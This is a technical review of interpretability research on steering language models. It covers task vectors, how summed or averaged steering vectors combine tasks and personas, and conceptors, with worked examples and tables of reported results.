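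The weights also depend on the content of the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations fitted more than one rule, such as both copying a character and transforming it. The model gave more attention to the demonstrations that fitted only one rule, and the difference was larger when the demonstrations could exchange information. If mixed prompts work the same way, their task vectors should be weighted averages of the single-task vectors. The weights would then depend on how clearly each demonstration identifies its task as well as how many demonstrations each task has, which could explain the uneven splits.

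### Averaging two task vectors

Xiong and colleagues tested the averaging idea on Llama-3 8B. They first plotted task vectors from mixed prompts on two axes. Vectors from prompts with two tasks lay roughly on the line between the two single-task vectors, at a point that matched each task's share of the demonstrations. This evidence is only suggestive, because they chose the axes to separate the groups, and two axes leave out nearly all of an activation's thousands of dimensions.

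The next experiment changed the model's behaviour. For each task, the researchers averaged the task vector over 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each. They then combined the vectors for two tasks with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

V = λ·V1 + (1 − λ)·V2

They substituted V into a prompt that contained only a query and measured the probability of each task's answer over 100 queries. For comparison, they gave the model ordinary prompts in which a share λ of the demonstrations came from the first task. They tested two pairs of tasks, one copying the first or the second number in the query and the other translating a number into German or Italian.

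The averaged vectors produced superposition, since both answers received probability and the balance between them shifted with λ. But they put more probability on irrelevant outputs than the mixed prompts did. In the translation test, irrelevant outputs had a large total probability, although the German and Italian answers were usually the two most likely. The answer probabilities also changed less linearly with λ. Xiong and colleagues conclude that averaging is enough to produce superposition but "does not fully explain" it.

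Some of the irrelevant output would probably occur even without averaging, since Hendel and colleagues found that accuracy dropped somewhat even with the vector for a single task. The rest could occur because averaging activations is different from averaging probabilities.

A model gives every next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Suppose each vector changes the logits in proportion to its weight, and at full weight multiplies the odds of its own answer by 100. Without either vector, let the odds of answer A, answer B and all other outputs be 1 : 1 : 4. With both vectors at half weight (λ = 0.5), each answer's odds rise by a factor of √100 = 10, which gives 10 : 10 : 4. The table compares this with a true mixture of the two single-task distributions.

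| λ | True mixture: A, B, other | Averaged vectors: A, B, other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2%, 1.0%, 3.8% | 95.2%, 1.0%, 3.8% |
| 0.75 | 71.7%, 24.5%, 3.8% | 81.5%, 8.2%, 10.3% |
| 0.5 | 48.1%, 48.1%, 3.8% | 41.7%, 41.7%, 16.7% |

The averaged vectors give more probability to other outputs and respond less linearly to λ, the same two differences that Xiong and colleagues found. The example ignores the nonlinear layers after the substitution, so it shows only that averaging alone could cause both differences. Substituting a task vector taken directly from a mixed prompt would help test whether it does. If that vector produced as much irrelevant output as the average, the missing demonstrations would be the more likely cause.

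### A mixture of tasks and a conjunction of traits

Superposition is a mixture, in which each output follows one task or the other. A model asked to add 91 and 83 may answer "174" or "cent soixante-quatorze", but not both at once. Combining personas or styles usually requires a conjunction, in which each output shows both traits. For example, if a model is meant to be cheerful and concise, every reply should have both traits, not just one of them.

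Adding two trait vectors can produce mostly outputs that show both traits or mostly outputs that show only one. Suppose each vector multiplies the odds of its own trait by 9, starting from even odds, and their effects on the logits add. The odds of an output with neither trait, only the first, only the second, and both are then 1 : 9 : 9 : 81, so 81% of outputs show both. If the traits exclude each other, no output can show both, so the odds become 1 : 9 : 9 and each trait appears in about 47% of outputs.

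Success with exclusive tasks therefore shows only that one activation can make two separate answers likely, each of which the model could already produce for a single task. A conjunction requires the later layers to compute an output that neither vector would produce alone, and the effects of the two vectors may not multiply as neatly as in the example.

The mixture also disappears once the model starts writing. Xiong and colleagues report that after the first token, the model tends to continue with a single task, so an answer that begins in French usually continues in French. They call this "generation collapse". They describe giving sums in French as a composition of addition and translation, but their prompts included demonstrations of that combined task, so the model didn't have to combine the skills itself.

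Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested conjunctions of tasks with ordinary prompts on 12 open models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters. One task, marked with an asterisk, replaced two words with their opposites. Another, marked with a hash sign, swapped their order. A query with both symbols required both operations, so the answer to "* Rich Humble #" was "Proud Poor". The prompts included demonstrations of each simple task and usually some of the combined task.

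Models often performed only one operation, as in "Poor Proud" or "Humble Rich". Adding more demonstrations of the opposites task made that error more common. More demonstrations of both simple tasks generally lowered accuracy on the combination, even though the combination requires both skills. For Llama-13B, accuracy fell by 7.5% on average when the number of demonstrations per simple task rose from 2 to 30. More demonstrations of the combination itself raised accuracy.

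Liu and colleagues infer that a model matches the query to one of the demonstrated tasks, with a probability proportional to each task's number of demonstrations, as in a mixture. Strict proportionality seems too simple. With five demonstrations of the combined task, that task's share of the demonstrations falls from 56% to 8% as those of each simple task increase from 2 to 30, but average accuracy falls much less. The match also depends on the symbols used to mark the tasks. When the researchers marked the combined task with an unrelated symbol, extra demonstrations of the simple tasks had little effect.

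These failures happened without any steering, so they are not direct evidence about adding vectors. They do show that a model can have two skills demonstrated in its context and still not apply both to one query. The problem is specific to learning unfamiliar combinations from demonstrations, since models can easily give a cheerful, concise reply when instructed to.

### Why one task vector acts like one demonstration

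Some mixtures have a single right answer for every query. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", each letter switches case, so the answer is "d". This two-way task combines "to upper case" and "to lower case", and the query determines which one applies. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that a single task vector can't generally represent such a task.

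Their theory concerns a simplified transformer whose attention is linear, and tasks in which a matrix W turns each input vector x into an output y = Wx. The argument has three steps:

1. The trained model estimates W from its demonstrations. Apart from a constant factor, one layer uses W′ = y1·x1ᵀ + y2·x2ᵀ + … + yn·xnᵀ. Each term measures how much the query resembles one demonstration's input, and returns that amount of its output.
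2. The activation at the final arrow gathers a weighted sum of the inputs, x̄ = Σ βi·xi, and the same weighted sum of the outputs, ȳ = Σ βi·yi. This pair is the task vector.
3. A prompt with only a query and the injected task vector contains one pair, so the estimate becomes W′ = ȳ·x̄ᵀ.

The task vector thus acts as a single demonstration, whose input blends all the original inputs and whose output blends all the original outputs.

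The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. The matrix ȳ·x̄ᵀ has rank one because every output is a multiple of ȳ. A two-way task needs a matrix that turns x into y and y into x. With a rank-one matrix, both outputs lie on the same line, so y = c·x for some number c. Applying the matrix twice must return x, so c² = 1. The only solutions are y = x, where the task is copying, and y = −x, where it is negation.

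A two-letter example shows how blending demonstrations loses information. Let "a" be the vector (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1). The separate demonstrations "a → A" and "A → a" give a matrix that swaps the two numbers, as the task requires. Blending them equally gives a single demonstration with input (0.5, 0.5) and output (0.5, 0.5). The resulting matrix has 0.25 in every position and turns either letter into (0.25, 0.25), which favors neither case. This happens because blending also pairs each input with the other demonstration's output, which adds the rules "a → a" and "A → A" as strongly as the correct ones.

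The theory, taken literally, would also rule out many one-way tasks. Capitalising the alphabet requires 26 different outputs, but the outputs of a rank-one matrix all lie along a single direction. Yet task vectors capitalise letters well in real models, so the model's existing knowledge must supply most of the mapping. Real models can also copy the query. If a model copies a letter and then reverses only the component that marks its case, the correction has rank one and the two-way task becomes possible. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect trouble with two-way tasks in real models, but it doesn't prove that they are impossible.

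### Two-way tasks in Llama

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with the demonstrations in the prompt, then with the task vector.

| Task | Forward | Reverse | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100%, 91% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 55% |
| English to Italian | 84%, 78% | 82%, 74% | 70%, 47% |
| Present tense to gerund | 99%, 95% | 100%, 97% | 80%, 41% |
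| Singular to plural | 88%, 78% | 94%, 89% | 76%, 51% |
| Present to past tense | 98%, 91% | 99%, 96% | 52%, 33% |

Upper case is the clearest example. The model was always right with demonstrations, but only 55% of the time with the task vector. When it was wrong, it had usually chosen the right letter in the wrong case. Other two-way tasks were hard even with demonstrations. When the model had to convert between present and past tense, its accuracy with demonstrations was nearly 100% for either direction alone but 52% when the two were mixed, so the vector isn't responsible for the whole drop. Over the eight two-way tasks, accuracy averaged 69% with demonstrations and 42% with task vectors.

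These figures fit the idea that the task vector leaves the model guessing the direction. If guessing wrong always gives a wrong answer, the two-way accuracy should be half the vector's average one-way accuracy. That prediction also averages 42% over the eight tasks, but the past tense scored 14 points lower than predicted and plurals 9 points higher.

Copying and antonyms were exceptions, with task-vector accuracies of 98% and 73%. Dong and colleagues connect them to the two solutions y = x and y = −x. A simpler explanation is that both tasks are the same in either direction. The instruction "give the opposite" works for both "happy" and "sad", but "give the gerund" doesn't help when the query is already a gerund.

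The failures may also have a cause unrelated to rank. When the demonstrations are in the prompt, the final token can attend mainly to the ones that resemble the query, such as those that start with a lower-case letter. A task vector extracted with a different query fixes the balance between the two directions of the task before the model processes the real query. Researchers could instead extract a vector from the written instruction "switch the case of this letter". If that vector worked, one vector could represent a two-way task, and the problem would be blending the demonstrations.

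Dong and colleagues also injected a separate task vector at every arrow in Llama-13B prompts that still contained one to four demonstrations. The vectors occupied different positions, so none erased another. Compared with replacing only the final arrow's activation, this raised accuracy on two-way tasks by only 1.3 to 2.1 points, for example from 70.4% to 72.5% with four demonstrations. The theory would allow a higher rank with several vectors, but each vector still came from a prompt that mixed both directions, so the extra ones may have added little new information.

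The claim that a task vector works like one demonstration is only loosely true of real models. In Llama-13B, a task vector in a prompt without demonstrations scored 85% on linguistic tasks, compared with 56% for one ordinary demonstration. A blend of ten demonstrations can be much more useful than one, even when it enters the model as a single vector. Hendel and colleagues had already limited their claims to cases in which one task vector is enough, and suggested that more complex tasks might need a richer representation.

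### Splitting one task vector into components

If a task vector has distinct parts, researchers might be able to adjust or recombine them instead of averaging whole vectors. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, split vectors for classification tasks into three parts:

- The task-recognition component raises the logits of all the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", so that the model answers with one of them.
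- The task-learning component separates the correct label from the others.
- The residual is everything else in the vector.

Their task vector is a difference rather than a whole activation. They subtract the final token's activation for the query alone from its activation when the prompt also contains an instruction or demonstrations, and average over 256 queries. The directions for the components come from the vectors that the model's output step uses to compute each label's logit. For two labels with output vectors p and n, the recognition direction is p + n and the learning direction is p − n. The researchers project the task vector onto these directions to get v_R and v_L, and call the remainder r. They then steer with

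u = α·v_R + β·v_L + r

where α = β = 1 gives the original vector. Before adding u, they rescale it to the length of the current activation, so changing α and β alters its direction but not its strength.

Any vector can be divided in this way, so the experiments have to show that the parts do different things. The researchers injected each component alone in two binary classification tasks, one on the sentiment of film reviews and the other on whether a sentence is subjective. The recognition component substantially changed the model's preference for the labels over other words but barely changed its preference between the two labels. The learning component changed the preference for the correct label over the incorrect one, but it also changed the preference for the labels over other words. In some settings, injecting more of the recognition component did not keep strengthening its effect.

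The name "task learning" may overstate what the component does. It is the same for every query in a task, so at the injection site it favours the same label whether or not that label is correct. It can correct a model's bias towards one label, but information about each query has to come from elsewhere in the model.

Horiba and colleagues also searched for the best α and β between 0 and 2 on five models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They checked the results for two Llama models on 500 new examples from each of four tasks. Accuracy rose in all 16 cases, by an average of 43 percentage points for vectors from instructions and 8 points for vectors from demonstrations.

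The large gains partly reflect how the researchers chose the layer. They picked the one where the adjusted vector did best and tested the original vector there too, even if it worked better at another layer. For film reviews on Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction vector's accuracy at the chosen layer rose from 0.4% to 84.2% after adjustment. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the original vector must have made the model write something other than a label. The adjustment may have helped mostly by getting the model to answer with a label.

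A fairer comparison used the layer where the original vector did best and also searched along random directions. Random directions improved accuracy too. The recognition and learning directions did clearly better than random ones for vectors from instructions, but the difference was smaller for vectors from demonstrations. On a harder task, recognising implied commitments and refusals in Japanese replies about financial matters, the method helped the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but did little or nothing for the 8-billion-parameter one.

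The experiments adjust the parts of one task vector but do not combine parts from different tasks. Horiba and colleagues show mathematically that the components would have additive effects on log odds if their interactions were small, but they do not test this condition. The way the parts are defined also limits which combinations would be meaningful. A contrast between "positive" and "negative" doesn't help sort news by topic, and two tasks with the same labels already have the same recognition direction. The most informative swap would use two tasks that share labels but apply different rules, such as judging a sentence's sentiment and judging whether it accepts a request. If swapping the residuals also swapped the rules, the residual would contain the part of the task that the two named components leave out.

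## Summed vectors compared with vectors made for the combination

The level test compares a sum of vectors with each vector alone. Another useful comparison is between the sum and a single vector made directly for the combination, such as one extracted from characters who are both logical and imaginative. If the sum comes close to that vector, the separate vectors contain most of what is needed to produce the combination.

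In the two main comparisons, the sum captured much but not all of the combination. For pairs of personality functions, the best weighted sum accounted for 84 to 93% of the joint vector's squared length. For tasks such as giving the French antonym of an English word, the sum reached 43 to 84% of the accuracy of a vector optimised for the combined task. Both ranges need careful interpretation, partly because a vector made for the combination isn't always the best possible.

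### Joint vectors for Jungian functions

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies eight "cognitive functions" derived from the work of Carl Jung: the introverted and extraverted forms of thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition. For example, introverted thinking (Ti) covers attention to logical consistency, and extraverted intuition (Ne) covers exploring possibilities. The typology is controversial in psychology and has less evidence behind it than the Big Five, so the paper uses it only to label behaviour.

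Suppose that steering with a vector u changes the model's eight questionnaire scores by Δ(u). The objective for two functions at once is

J(u) = Δ(u)·(e1 + e2) / ‖e1 + e2‖

where e1 and e2 pick out the two target scores. This equals the sum of the two score changes divided by √2, and the ideal joint vector is the u that makes it largest. A gain of 20 points on one function and none on the other counts as much as 10 points on each, so a vector can do well on this objective without expressing both functions.

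Searching through all possible vectors is impractical, so the researchers approximate the ideal one with a difference of means:

1. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, such as Jay Gatsby and Sancho Panza, using traits from human ratings.
2. The model under study plays each character and fills in a questionnaire, which gives a score from 0 to 100 for each function.
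3. For a single function, the researchers take the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest. For a joint target, they rank the characters by the sum of the two scores instead.
4. The model answers five open questions as each of these characters, and the researchers take the high group's mean response activation minus the low group's.

### Working back from the joint vector

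Earlier studies chose a way to combine single vectors and then tested the result. Zai and colleagues reverse this in a procedure they call backtracking. They start with the joint vector u12, rescaled to length 1, and look for the weights on the two single vectors that leave the smallest residual:

r = u12 − w1·u1 − w2·u2

A residual of length 0 would mean that the single vectors fully explain the joint vector, and a length of 1 would mean that they explain none of it. This weighted sum is the only combining function tested, although the procedure would also allow nonlinear ones.

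They tested twelve joint targets, each pairing an introverted function with an extraverted one. The third column below is the mean squared residual, which is the average share of a joint vector's squared length outside the span of the single vectors.

| Model | Average residual | Share outside the span | Average residual with unrelated functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 16% | 0.77 |
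| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 13% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 7% | 0.38 |

The fitted sum is close to the joint vector, since a residual of 0.38 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.92. The right pair of functions also fits about twice as well as an unrelated pair. Unrelated pairs still fit much better than a random vector, which leaves a residual of 1.00. All the vectors come from role-played characters, so they probably share a direction that has little to do with any particular function.

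Some joint vectors lie much further outside the span. For introverted sensing with extraverted intuition (Si + Ne), the residual was between 0.60 and 0.68 on all three models, which leaves 36 to 46% of the squared length unexplained. On Gemma, the fitted weight for Ne was −0.69, so the best approximation subtracts the Ne vector even though the joint vector is meant to increase Ne. That joint vector may be a poor one. The paper reports the effect on behaviour of only one joint vector, Ti + Ne on Llama.

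A low residual doesn't show that plain addition would work either, because backtracking fits the weights to the joint vector. For Ti + Ne on Llama, the weights were 0.93 and 0.25, so the joint vector is mostly the Ti vector. The fitted sum has a squared length of 1 − ‖r‖². If the single vectors have length 1, this squared length and the weights imply that their cosine similarity is −0.14. An equal sum of the two would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.77 with the joint vector, compared with 0.93 for the fitted sum.

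Gemma's result for introverted thinking with extraverted feeling (Ti + Fe) is more extreme. The residual is only 0.19, but the weights are 1.89 and 1.00, which implies that the single vectors are almost opposite (c = −0.95). Adding them with equal weights would nearly cancel them out, and the remainder would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with the joint vector. Half of Gemma's targets also have one weight with an absolute value of 0.15 or less, so their low residuals mostly show that the joint vector resembles one of the two single vectors.

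The residuals could also be partly noise. Each group has only ten characters, and their accidental features can shift the vector in almost any direction, usually out of the plane of the two single vectors. If extracting the same vector from two separate sets of characters gave a cosine similarity of 0.92, sampling alone could produce a residual of about 0.38. But some characters probably belong to both a joint group and a single-function group, which makes the vectors more similar than they would be if the groups shared no characters. Repeating the extraction with separate sets of characters would measure both effects.

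Zai and colleagues did not steer with the fitted sums, so it is unknown whether the part of the joint vector that the sums miss affects behaviour. The joint vector for Ti + Ne moved both scores together on Llama, but these scores come from the steered model's answers about itself. The unsteered model already scored 88 for Ti and 86 for Ne, which left little room for an increase. In the single-function tests, no score on any model rose by more than 10.8 points, and most of the steering range came from lowering scores.

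### Summed task vectors

Tasks with a correct answer allow a clearer comparison of behaviour. In an early experiment on GPT-J, Todd and colleagues built a function vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list out of three others:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

"First-copy" repeats the first item in the list, so subtracting it from "first-capital" removes the instruction to use the first item. They compared the result with a function vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task. The table gives accuracy on four of their eight tasks.

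| Task for the last item | Ten demonstrations in the prompt | Vector for the combined task | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The sum did better than the direct vector on seven of the eight tasks, though once by only one percentage point, so a vector extracted for the combination is not an upper limit on what addition can achieve. GPT-J scored only 32% on capitals even with demonstrations, so activations from those prompts may have contained a weak version of the task, while the simpler tasks gave cleaner vectors.

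A vector optimised for the combined task is a harder standard to beat. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, learned vectors for Llama 3 8B from ten examples per task. They added each vector Δ to the outputs of the attention heads at layer 4, at the last token of the prompt, and chose the Δ that minimises

average of −log P(correct answer) + γ·Σ|Δ_i| + λ·Σ‖Δ_h‖

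where Δ_i is a single number in the vector and Δ_h is the part that acts on one attention head. The first term is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The other two favour vectors that change few numbers and few heads, because a vector of 4,096 numbers could otherwise fit ten examples perfectly without learning the task.

For combined tasks, the vector was either the sum of two vectors learned separately or a new one learned from ten examples of the combination. Each cell below gives the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one, then the share that GPT-4 accepted as correct.

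| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | Vector re-optimised for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 32%, 73% | 55%, 90% |
| German antonym | 24%, 31% | 55%, 72% |
| French synonym | 64%, 85% | 77%, 94% |
| German synonym | 60%, 90% | 78%, 98% |

Re-optimising raised exact matches by 12 to 31 percentage points. The sum still did fairly well, given that it used no examples of the combined task and kept both vectors at their original strength.

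The synonym results probably overstate how well addition works. "Big" and "large" can both become "grand" in French, so a vector that only translates would often give an acceptable answer. This would explain why the sum scored 64% on French synonyms when the synonym vector alone scored 35% on English ones.

Antonyms are a better test of addition because translating the word without finding its antonym gives a wrong answer. Alone, the French vector scored 79.5% and the antonym vector 51.4%. If the two steps succeeded independently, their sum would score about 41%, but it scored 32%. The same calculation for German gives 32%, but the sum scored 24%. Addition therefore seems to lose a fifth to a quarter of the expected accuracy, though this estimate is rough and the French score has a reported margin of 14 points.

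### The order of two steps

Giving a French antonym means applying one task to the result of another. If f finds the antonym of a word x and g translates into French, the answer is g(f(x)). The order of the tasks usually matters, but the sum of their vectors is the same in either order (v_f + v_g = v_g + v_f). For example, adding 10 to 5 and then doubling gives 30, while doubling 5 and then adding 10 gives 20. The sum of an "add 10" vector and a "double" vector is the same in both cases, so it can produce at most one of these answers.

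The French antonym task does not reveal this problem because both orders lead to the same word. "Hot" becomes "cold" and then "froid", or "chaud" and then "froid". The same is true of the German and synonym tasks, and of Todd and colleagues' list tasks, where choosing the last country and naming its capital gives the same answer as naming every capital and choosing the last.

For tasks where the order matters, the interaction term has to carry it. The sum d_f + d_g is the same for both orders, so subtracting one interaction term from the other gives

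interaction(f, then g) − interaction(g, then f) = d(f, then g) − d(g, then f)

If the two combined prompts shift the activations differently, at least one of the interaction terms must be nonzero. Adding the vectors at different layers would remove the symmetry, because the model would process the first vector through some layers before the second was added. Testing "add 10" and "double" in both layer arrangements would show whether the model performs the steps in the order their vectors were added.

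A model may also fail to chain two steps even without steering. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested 18 two-step tasks, including "add 10, then double", with ten demonstrations in the prompt. On examples where the model could do each step separately, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 still failed to combine them 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. Across four of the tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter one. A summed vector may therefore fail in a small model because the model can't chain those steps, so it is worth also testing a vector made for the combination.

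Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that the 3-billion-parameter model doesn't always work through the intermediate answer. The logit lens showed the English antonym appearing before its Spanish translation. But when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became readable, even when the year was correct. Models tended to skip the intermediate answer on tasks where a fixed shift connects the input word's vector to the output word's. If the model goes straight from the film to the year, adding a "name the director" vector may have nothing to act on. French antonyms may also be an easy case for addition because the model works through the English antonym first.

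### Conceptors and their AND operation

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount. A conceptor is a matrix that describes the region a set of activations occupies. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, introduced conceptors for networks that feed their own state back into themselves at each step. To make one, researchers collect n activations as the rows of a matrix X and compute

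R = XᵀX / n

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

R records how far the activations extend in each direction, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The number α is the aperture, which sets how much the conceptor lets through. If the activations have an average squared size of σ along one of R's main directions, the conceptor multiplies that component by

γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

The conceptor C weakens the directions a task rarely uses. With α = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its size, while one with σ = 1/9 keeps 10%. Steering replaces the activation h with β·C·h, where β sets the overall strength.

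Jaeger also defined logical operations on conceptors:

NOT A = I − A

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

When two conceptors have the same main directions, these operations act on each direction separately. The table shows the fraction of a component that remains.

| Kept by A | Kept by B | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
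| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

AND keeps a direction only if both conceptors keep it, so it works worst for perpendicular concepts. If A uses only one direction and B only another, A AND B is zero and removes both. Adding two perpendicular vectors keeps the full component of each. AND doesn't solve the problem of order either, since A AND B equals B AND A.

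Combining conceptors with AND is also difficult when they come from few examples. A conceptor from 100 prompts covers at most 100 directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. Two such conceptors will usually have no direction exactly in common, so their AND would be zero by Jaeger's strict definition. The software therefore has to treat nearly shared directions as shared, and the results may depend on how it does this.

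### AND in GPT-J and Gemma

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) tested combined steering on GPT-J, already an old model at the time. For three combined tasks, including French antonyms, it compared two single-task conceptors joined with AND to the average of two single-task vectors. The joined conceptors were more accurate on all three tasks, and on French antonyms they were also more accurate than a vector made from demonstrations of the combined task. When a conceptor and a vector were both made from the same combined-task demonstrations, the conceptor was more accurate on all three tasks.

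The averaged vector was a weak baseline. Averaging halves each vector, the same dilution that affected writing styles, although the researchers searched for the best coefficient between 0.5 and 5, which could have made up for it. A bigger weakness is that they used plain averages of activations, which Todd and colleagues had found far less effective than function vectors. Subtracting the model's general average activation would also have helped, since on single tasks it raised the accuracy achieved by adding a vector from 20.5% to 31.2% for antonyms and from 32.0% to 63.9% for capitals.

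Conceptors scored 52.1% and 81.6% on those two single tasks without that correction, so they were already ahead before Postmus and Abreu combined anything. AND's lead may come from this earlier advantage rather than from combining the tasks better.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tested AND on the newer Gemma-2-2B-IT. They built each conceptor from both sides of a concept, such as positive and negative sentences together. A sentiment conceptor is therefore meant to make the model focus on feelings, whether good or bad. They measured the overlap between two concepts using the ten main directions of each:

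overlap = ‖V_Aᵀ·V_B‖² / 10

where the columns of V_A and V_B are those directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones. It was 0.19 for political leaning and sentiment, and 0.50 for views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights.

For each pair, the model answered 300 multiple-choice questions. In each question, one option matched both concepts, two matched one concept each, and one was neutral. The table shows the average probability the model gave to three of these options. "First" means political leaning or abortion, and "second" means sentiment or LGBTQ rights.

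| Pair and steering | Both | First only | Second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and sentiment, none | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Political and sentiment, AND | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights, none | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For the nearly perpendicular pair, AND raised the probability of "both" by only 0.06, and the model didn't choose that option more often. AND also made "political only" more likely and "sentiment only" less likely, so it didn't strengthen the two concepts evenly. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues attribute the weak result to the small overlap and recommend AND for related concepts.

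The second pair doesn't support that explanation well. The overlap for abortion and LGBTQ rights was more than twice as large as for the first pair, so AND should have retained more if the explanation were right. But AND raised the probability of "both" from 0.29 to 0.34, and this gain of 0.05 was no larger than the first pair's. With only two pairs and such small changes, the effect of overlap on behaviour remains unclear.

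AND NOT gave more selective results. Steering towards sentiment but not politics raised the "sentiment only" option from 0.27 to 0.33. Steering towards abortion but not LGBTQ rights raised "abortion only" from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered "LGBTQ only" from 0.31 to 0.22.

In tests with one concept, conceptors also produced less broken text than vectors, but only in a mild form that mixes the filtered activation with the original. In that form, 13% of settings more than doubled the usual length of the replies, which the researchers treat as a sign of breakdown, compared with 30% for difference-of-means vectors and 38% for conceptors when the filtered activation fully replaced the original. The tests of combinations left out summed vectors, so they don't test the prediction, based on the geometry of perpendicular concepts, that addition would handle political leaning and sentiment better than AND.

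## A persona and a task in one role prompt

A role prompt such as "As Warren Buffett, comment on whether universal basic income is a good policy" gives a model a persona and a task in one sentence. In a study of these prompts published in May 2026, Xu replaced the activation from the whole prompt with the sum of a persona shift and a task shift near the start of the answer, and the output barely changed. But when Xu deleted the persona text and injected the same sum, the model did not take on the persona. Even injecting the true activation from the full prompt worked only slightly better.

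The evidence for the failure is stronger than the evidence for the success. When the persona text is in the prompt, later layers can still attend to it, so replacing one early activation may do little harm even if the replacement is wrong.

### Four prompts and an interaction term

For each combination of persona and task, Xu compares the activations from four prompts. The baseline persona is "a thoughtful person", and the baseline task is to advise someone facing a difficult decision.

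| | Chosen task (Y) | Baseline task |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen persona (X) | h_XY | h_XB |
| Baseline persona | h_BY | h_BB |

The persona shift is the change from swapping only the persona, and the task shift is the change from swapping only the task:

Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB

Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB

The additive prediction for the full prompt is h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y, and the interaction term becomes

interaction = (h_XY − h_BY) − (h_XB − h_BB)

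Written this way, the term compares the persona's effect on the chosen task with its effect on the baseline task. If Buffett's name changes the activation in the same way for both tasks, the interaction is zero.

The result depends on the baseline task, since a different one would give a different persona shift and a different interaction. Every persona shift here comes from a prompt about giving advice, which suits some personas better than others. Xu's empathetic counsellor persona, for example, might change advice a great deal but a haiku very little.

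Word order also matters. The words "As Warren Buffett" come before the task, so their activations are the same whatever task follows. The interaction is exactly zero at those words and can arise only once the task begins. Over the task itself, the four prompts contain different words, so their activations are hard to compare. Comparing activations at the last prompt token avoids this problem if the chat template ends every prompt the same way.

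Xu used two grids of prompts that pair personas with tasks. The short grid has 12 cells, pairing Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou with three tasks. The long grid has 48 cells, pairing eight detailed personas, such as a head chef who has run three Michelin-starred kitchens, with six tasks. All three models, Gemma-2-2B and the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, completed the short grid. Only Gemma and the smaller Qwen model completed the long one.

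### Substituting the sum at the last prompt token

To test the additive prediction, Xu first lets the model continue the untouched prompt for ten tokens. Xu then replaces one activation with the prediction, feeds the model the same ten tokens, and compares its probabilities with the original ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t)·log[p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) is the original probability of token t, q(t) is its probability after the substitution, and the sum covers all tokens. A KL of 0 means the two distributions are identical. If the original probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.9 and 0.1, and the substitution changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the KL is 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037.

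The table shows the median KL on Gemma, which has 26 layers. The last column is e^(−KL). If the KL uses natural logarithms and is averaged per token, this is the geometric mean of the factor by which the substitution changes the probability of each token the model would have produced.

| Layer of the substitution | Median KL | Probability retained |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 99.96% |
| 10 | 0.033 | 97% |
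| 14 | 0.371 | 69% |
| 18 | 1.371 | 25% |

The sum is an almost perfect replacement at layer 6 but a poor one at layer 18. Xu found similar additivity at the first two generated tokens, and in an early to middle band of layers on the Qwen models. The long grid also gave low KL values, but some cells had large errors, especially in late layers, and a median can hide these errors.

The cosine similarities indicate that the persona and task shifts are only partly orthogonal. The size of the interaction term poorly predicted the KL. Xu suggests that rescaling may explain some of this, but did not test it. If the sum points in the right direction but is 20% too long, the next block rescales its input, which removes most of the excess length. Another possibility is that part of the interaction lies in directions that later layers hardly use.

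### Would the wrong activation do as well?

A low KL means that the substitution changed the model's output little, but the sum may still lack the right information. At layer 6, the last prompt token may have collected little information about the persona. The remaining 20 layers can still attend to the words "Warren Buffett", which the substitution leaves unchanged, and recover the missing information from them.

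A simple control would be to substitute the baseline activation h_BB alone, with neither the persona shift nor the task shift. The share of the damage that the shifts prevent would then be

score = 1 − KL(sum) / KL(baseline alone)

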